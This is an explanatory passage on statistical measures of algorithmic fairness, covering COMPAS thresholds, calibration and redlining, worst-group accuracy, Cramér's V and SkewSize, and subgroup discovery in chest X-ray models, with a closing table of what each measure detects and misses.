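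Error rates average over people far from the decision threshold as well as those near it, a problem economists call infra-marginality. Corbett-Davies and Goel argue that fairness depends on whether a decision-maker applies the same standard to borderline cases from each group. They derive the threshold from costs and benefits. For example, if preventing a violent crime is worth four times the cost of detaining one person, a court should detain defendants whose risk is at least 25%.

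In Broward County, police rearrested 21% of Black defendants and 12% of white defendants for violent offences. A common threshold of 25% therefore produces a much higher false positive rate for Black defendants, even though the AUC is about the same for both groups (0.76 and 0.75). The optimal thresholds for equalising the rates would be 31% for Black defendants and 17% for white defendants. (Corbett-Davies and Goel print these two figures the other way round, but their argument only works in this order.) The court would then detain white defendants with a 20% risk and release Black defendants with a 30% risk. Corbett-Davies and Goel argue that this can hurt both groups, because white defendants face too strict a standard and Black communities bear most of the harm if released high-risk defendants commit further crimes there.

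A group's false positive rate can also change without any change in how a court treats defendants. Suppose a court detains 100 of the 400 defendants in a group who would not reoffend, a rate of 25%. Police then start arresting people in the group for minor drug offences, which adds 100 low-risk defendants who would not reoffend either. The court releases all of them, and the rate falls to 20% even though the extra arrests have made the group worse off.

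The same objection applies to the PPV. Analysts testing for discrimination by police often compare the share of searches in each group that find something illegal, which is the PPV of the decision to search. Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2016), in *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination*, examined 4.5 million police stops in North Carolina and found that this comparison can mislead in practice. Their alternative method estimates both each group's distribution of risk and the threshold officers apply to that group. This is easier for an algorithm. Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2017) note in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* that anyone with access to the system can read the thresholds directly.

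### Replies in defence of error rates

Unlike the coins' labels, which are exact, a risk score of 0.6 is the frequency of an outcome among people with the same recorded inputs. Suppose the "60%" coins in room B were an equal mixture of 90% and 30% coins that nobody had measured separately. The scores would still be calibrated, and every figure in the table would stay the same. But better measurement would reduce the errors in room B, so whoever labelled the coins would be partly responsible for the gap. The amount of noise in predictions about real people also depends on which inputs the developers chose.

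Hedden accepts that the example also differs from cases like COMPAS because race influences people's circumstances and behaviour, while the room does not influence the coins. According to a summary of a critical reply, published by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, Hedden is right that the criteria are not necessary for fairness in every system, but they remain relevant and may be necessary for some of the most widely used ones.

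Hellman (2020), in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, gives a different reason for comparing error rates. Hellman argues that whether a score means the same thing for two groups matters for deciding what to believe about a person, but fairness usually concerns what to do, which depends on how the errors are distributed. Hellman recommends comparing the ratio of the false positive rate to the false negative rate. In the hospital example, this ratio is 1 to 9 for group A and 9 to 1 for group B, as if a miss mattered far less in group A than in group B. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Babic and Johnson King treat unequal ratios as prima facie evidence that a decision-maker does not care equally about the groups.

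Unequal ratios still do not prove unfairness. Hedden's algorithm applies the same rule to everyone, yet its ratio is 3 to 1 in room A and 1 to 1 in room B. Hellman says that unequal ratios suggest unfairness without constituting it. They are a reason to look for biased data or for an earlier injustice that the algorithm makes worse. Hedden also allows that violating a criterion may be evidence of unfairness, and that the strength of this evidence depends on how many clear and unclear cases each group has.

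Loi, Herlitz and Heidari challenge the threshold argument more directly. They argue that people who are equal in whatever justifies unequal outcomes should have the same statistical prospects of benefit or harm. If a person's future conduct justifies detention, two people who would not reoffend should be equally likely to go free, which means equal false positive rates. If the justification is the risk that a court can estimate today, a common threshold is enough. The dispute is therefore partly about what a court may use to justify detention.

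Kasy (2024) argues in *Algorithmic bias and racial inequality* that most definitions of bias measure a departure from what would be most profitable for the decision-maker. Kasy says researchers should instead study how automated decisions change people's welfare. Kasy's criticism applies to a common threshold when a bank sets it to maximise profit. It applies less when the threshold reflects the costs and benefits to the people affected, as Corbett-Davies and Goel intend.

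Because of the threshold objection, an audit cannot treat a classifier's unequal error rates as proof of group bias. The unequal rates may still be harmful, and the recorded inputs may still have been worse for one group than for the other.

### Calibrated scores and unfair treatment

Calibration has the opposite weakness, since developers can satisfy it by discarding information. Corbett-Davies and Goel compare this with redlining, the illegal practice of refusing loans to whole neighbourhoods. A hypothetical bank lends to anyone whose risk of default is below 10%. Everyone in the north of the city has a 5% risk. In the south, half the residents have a 5% risk and half have a 35% risk, an average of 20%. One-fifth of group A and four-fifths of group B live in the south.

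If the bank scores applicants only by neighbourhood, it gives everyone in the south a 20% risk of default and refuses them a loan. The scores are perfectly calibrated for both groups, because 5% of northerners and 20% of southerners default in each group. But the bank turns away 80% of group B, and half of those people would have qualified if it had looked at their income and credit history.

The false positive rate does differ between the groups here. Among people who would have repaid, the bank refuses 77% of group B and 17% of group A. However, the rates would still differ, at 31% and 7%, if the bank used all the information, so a gap alone cannot show whether the bank is redlining. Comparing the bank's scores with those it could have produced from that information is more revealing.

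Calibration can also hide bias when risk is reported in coarse categories. A developer who reports only "low", "medium" and "high" risk can choose different cut-offs for two groups so that the categories are calibrated. A court that detained everyone in the "high" category would then detain some members of one group while releasing equally risky members of the other.

Calibration also depends on the choice of groups. Among defendants with a score of 0.3, 30% of both Black and white defendants might reoffend, but 40% of younger defendants and 20% of older ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports an argument by Hu (2025) that only a perfectly accurate algorithm can be calibrated for every group people belong to. Hu concludes that a score calibrated by race does not mean the same thing for everybody. A score that reproduces a bias in the labels will also pass a calibration test,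 just as it would pass an accuracy test.

### Worst-group accuracy and levelling down

Worst-group accuracy is a classifier's accuracy on the group for which it is least accurate. Closing a gap by making the classifier worse for the better-served group, which philosophers call levelling down, does not raise worst-group accuracy.

| | Group A | Group B | Gap | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
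| Original classifier | 90% | 80% | 10 points | 80% |
| Worse for A, same for B | 80% | 80% | 0 points | 80% |
| Same for A, better for B | 90% | 85% | 5 points | 85% |
| Much worse for A, slightly better for B | 82% | 81% | 1 point | 81% |

Judged by the gap, the second classifier is the best of the four, although it helps nobody. Worst-group accuracy correctly favours the third.

Corbett-Davies and Goel use the COMPAS data to show that closing a gap in error rates can make predictions much worse. They merged low-risk and high-risk Black defendants into larger and larger sets and gave everyone in a set its average risk. As the scores moved towards the overall average, fewer Black defendants passed the 25% threshold for detention, and their false positive rate fell. It matched the rate for white defendants only when the AUC for Black defendants had dropped from 0.76 to 0.57, barely better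 than guessing. The Black defendants whom the court would still detain were "simply unlucky" rather than the riskiest. The lower of the two groups' AUCs fell from 0.75 to 0.57, so a worst-group measure based on AUC would have revealed the decline. This was a deliberate demonstration on one dataset, so it doesn't show how often fairness methods have this effect in practice.

Worst-group accuracy has limits too. It ignores everyone outside the worst group, so it rates the last classifier in the table higher than the original, even though group A loses eight points and group B gains one. In the hospital example it is 80%, which doesn't distinguish misses from false alarms. In Hedden's example it is only 60%, although that is the best anyone could achieve. Sampling error also tends to make it too low when some groups are small.

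### Different mistakes with equal accuracy

When there are more than two classes, a classifier can give different groups different wrong labels. *Evaluating Model Bias Requires Characterizing its Mistakes* (Albuquerque, Schrouff and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of two models that predict occupations from photographs. Both correctly classify 77% of doctors, for women and men alike. The first makes similar mistakes for both sexes, while the second tends to label female doctors as nurses and male doctors as surgeons. Accuracy, worst-group accuracy and the accuracy gap are the same for both models.

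Their measure, SkewSize, starts from a table for each true class, with a row for each group and a column for each predicted class. Cramér's V then measures how strongly the predictions depend on the group:

$$V = \sqrt{\frac{\chi^2}{N \cdot DF}}, \qquad \chi^2 = \sum_k \frac{(o_k - e_k)^2}{e_k}.$$

Here $o_k$ is the number of cases in cell $k$ of the table, $e_k$ is the number expected if predictions did not depend on the group, $N$ is the total number of cases, and $DF$ is 1 when there are two groups. V runs from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association).

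Suppose a model correctly classifies 77 of 100 female doctors and 77 of 100 male doctors, but labels the other 23 women as nurses and the other 23 men as surgeons. If gender and predicted label were not associated, the expected count would be 11.5 women and 11.5 men in each wrong category. Each of these four cells differs from its expected count by 11.5 and so adds $11.5^2/11.5 = 11.5$ to $\chi^2$, which gives $\chi^2 = 46$ and $V = \sqrt{46/200} = 0.48$. Albuquerque and colleagues call values from 0.3 to 0.5 medium and values above 0.5 large. V would be zero if the model had split its errors the same way for both groups.

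In a test of whether V identifies the right class, networks learned to recognise three shapes in several colours from training data that lacked all the green examples of one shape. V was about 0.70 for that shape and at most 0.03 for the others. For two of the three networks, measures based on equalised odds were largest for a shape whose training data were complete, because a misclassified green example counts as a false positive for another shape.

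They then tested BLIP-2, a family of models that answer questions about images. For writers, one model's worst-group accuracy was within 0.6 points of its overall accuracy, but V was 0.26. For philosophers, the difference in accuracy was 35 points and V was 0.93. The test images came from an image generator, because no photograph collection was large enough. Some of the association may come from the generator. If it tends to draw female and male writers in different settings, a model could make different mistakes about them without using gender.

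SkewSize summarises the values of V for all classes by their skewness, which is high when most are small and a few are large:

$$\text{SkewSize} = \frac{\sum_i (V_i - \bar V)^3}{\left[\sum_i (V_i - \bar V)^2\right]^{3/2}}.$$

Albuquerque and colleagues treat a higher value as better, reasoning that strong bias is then confined to a few classes. But skewness depends only on the shape of the distribution, not on its level. A model with V values of 0, 0 and 0.03 for three classes has a SkewSize of 0.41, and so does a model with values of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.9. The V values for each class are much more informative than SkewSize. With only two classes, V adds little to the error rates because each case can be misclassified in only one way.

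Even a large V doesn't show what causes the association or whether it is harmful. Calling a doctor a nurse and calling a doctor a surgeon are both errors, and whether the pattern matters depends on what people use the model for.

### Groups that nobody recorded

All the measures so far require group labels. Hospitals often lack these labels, and the groups they do record may not be the ones that matter for performance. Subgroup discovery searches the data for groups instead. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* tried this on 223,228 chest X-rays, using the network that detects enlarged hearts.

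1. A second, general-purpose image network converts each X-ray into a list of numbers that describe its appearance.
2. A clustering algorithm sorts the images into groups by these numbers and by the first network's own predictions. It does not use the true labels.
3. The researchers form the groups on one set of images and assign the images of a separate test set to them.
4. They compute each group's performance and look for recorded characteristics that are unusually common in it, such as age, sex, a pacemaker or the direction of the X-ray.

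The 15 groups that emerged differed far more than the 17 groups defined by recorded characteristics.

| | Discovered groups | Recorded groups |
|---|---|---|
| True positive rate | 10% to 98% | 39% to 60% |
| AUC | 0.67 to 0.89 | 0.82 to 0.88 |

The contrast arises partly because the clustering uses the network's predictions. One group consists almost entirely of images that the network classified as positive. Its true positive rate is 98% and its true negative rate is 2%, but almost any set of images chosen this way would have similar rates. Sorting by prediction also groups images with similar scores, which tends to lower the AUC within a group. The group's accuracy of 61% shows that the network's positive predictions are often wrong, but the network's PPV would also show this.

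Other groups are more useful. In one, where heavier men were over-represented, the network found only 10% of the enlarged hearts (give or take about 10 points). The figures for men and for very obese patients did not reveal this failure. The second-worst group by accuracy contained many patients with pacemakers. The researchers retrained the network to do better on its worst group, using membership of this second group in place of pacemaker records. On the 200 test images annotated for pacemakers, balanced accuracy (the average of the true positive and true negative rates) rose from 70.0% to 73.2% for pacemaker cases. With so few images, chance could account for much of the gain.

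Nobody knows the true hidden groups in real data, so the researchers also ran a test in which the groups were known. They added bright lines and hospital tags to X-rays, mostly to those of ill patients, and trained a network on the altered images. The method separated all four combinations of line and tag without any information about either. But these marks were very conspicuous, and subtler differences may be harder to find.

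The groups also depend on the tool that describes the images. A network trained on biomedical images produced four groups linked to lung disease, while a general-purpose network produced none. Several groups matched no recorded characteristic, and two groups with similar profiles had true positive rates 24 percentage points apart. A hospital could still send images from a poorly served group to a specialist without knowing what the images have in common. But to decide whether the gap is group bias, it would need to know who is in the group and why the classifier performs poorly on their images.

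### What each measure detects, misses and needs

| Measure | Detects | Misses | Needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy gap | More mistakes overall in one group | Opposite patterns of misses and false alarms | Correct labels and known groups |
| Gaps in FPR and FNR (equalised odds) | Which kind of mistake is more common in each group | Whether different distributions of risk explain the gap; equally poor service for everyone | Enough positives and negatives in each group, and a fixed threshold |
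| PPV gap | Positive answers that are less reliable for one group | Missed cases; effects of base rates and risk distributions | Enough flagged people in each group |
| Calibration within groups | Scores that overstate or understate one group's risk | Discarded information, as in redlining; bias in the labels | Numerical scores, and enough people at each level |
| Worst-group accuracy | Poor service for the worst-served group, without rewarding levelling down | Kinds of mistakes; losses in other groups; whether anyone could do better | A complete list of groups, each of reasonable size |
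| Cramér's V and SkewSize | Different wrong answers for groups with the same true class | Causes and harm; in SkewSize, associations that are strong in every class | Three or more classes, and many examples of each class in each group |
| Subgroup discovery | Poor performance in groups that nobody recorded | Causes; groups that look alike to the clustering algorithm | Descriptions of the images, the classifier's predictions, labels to measure performance, and experts to interpret the groups |
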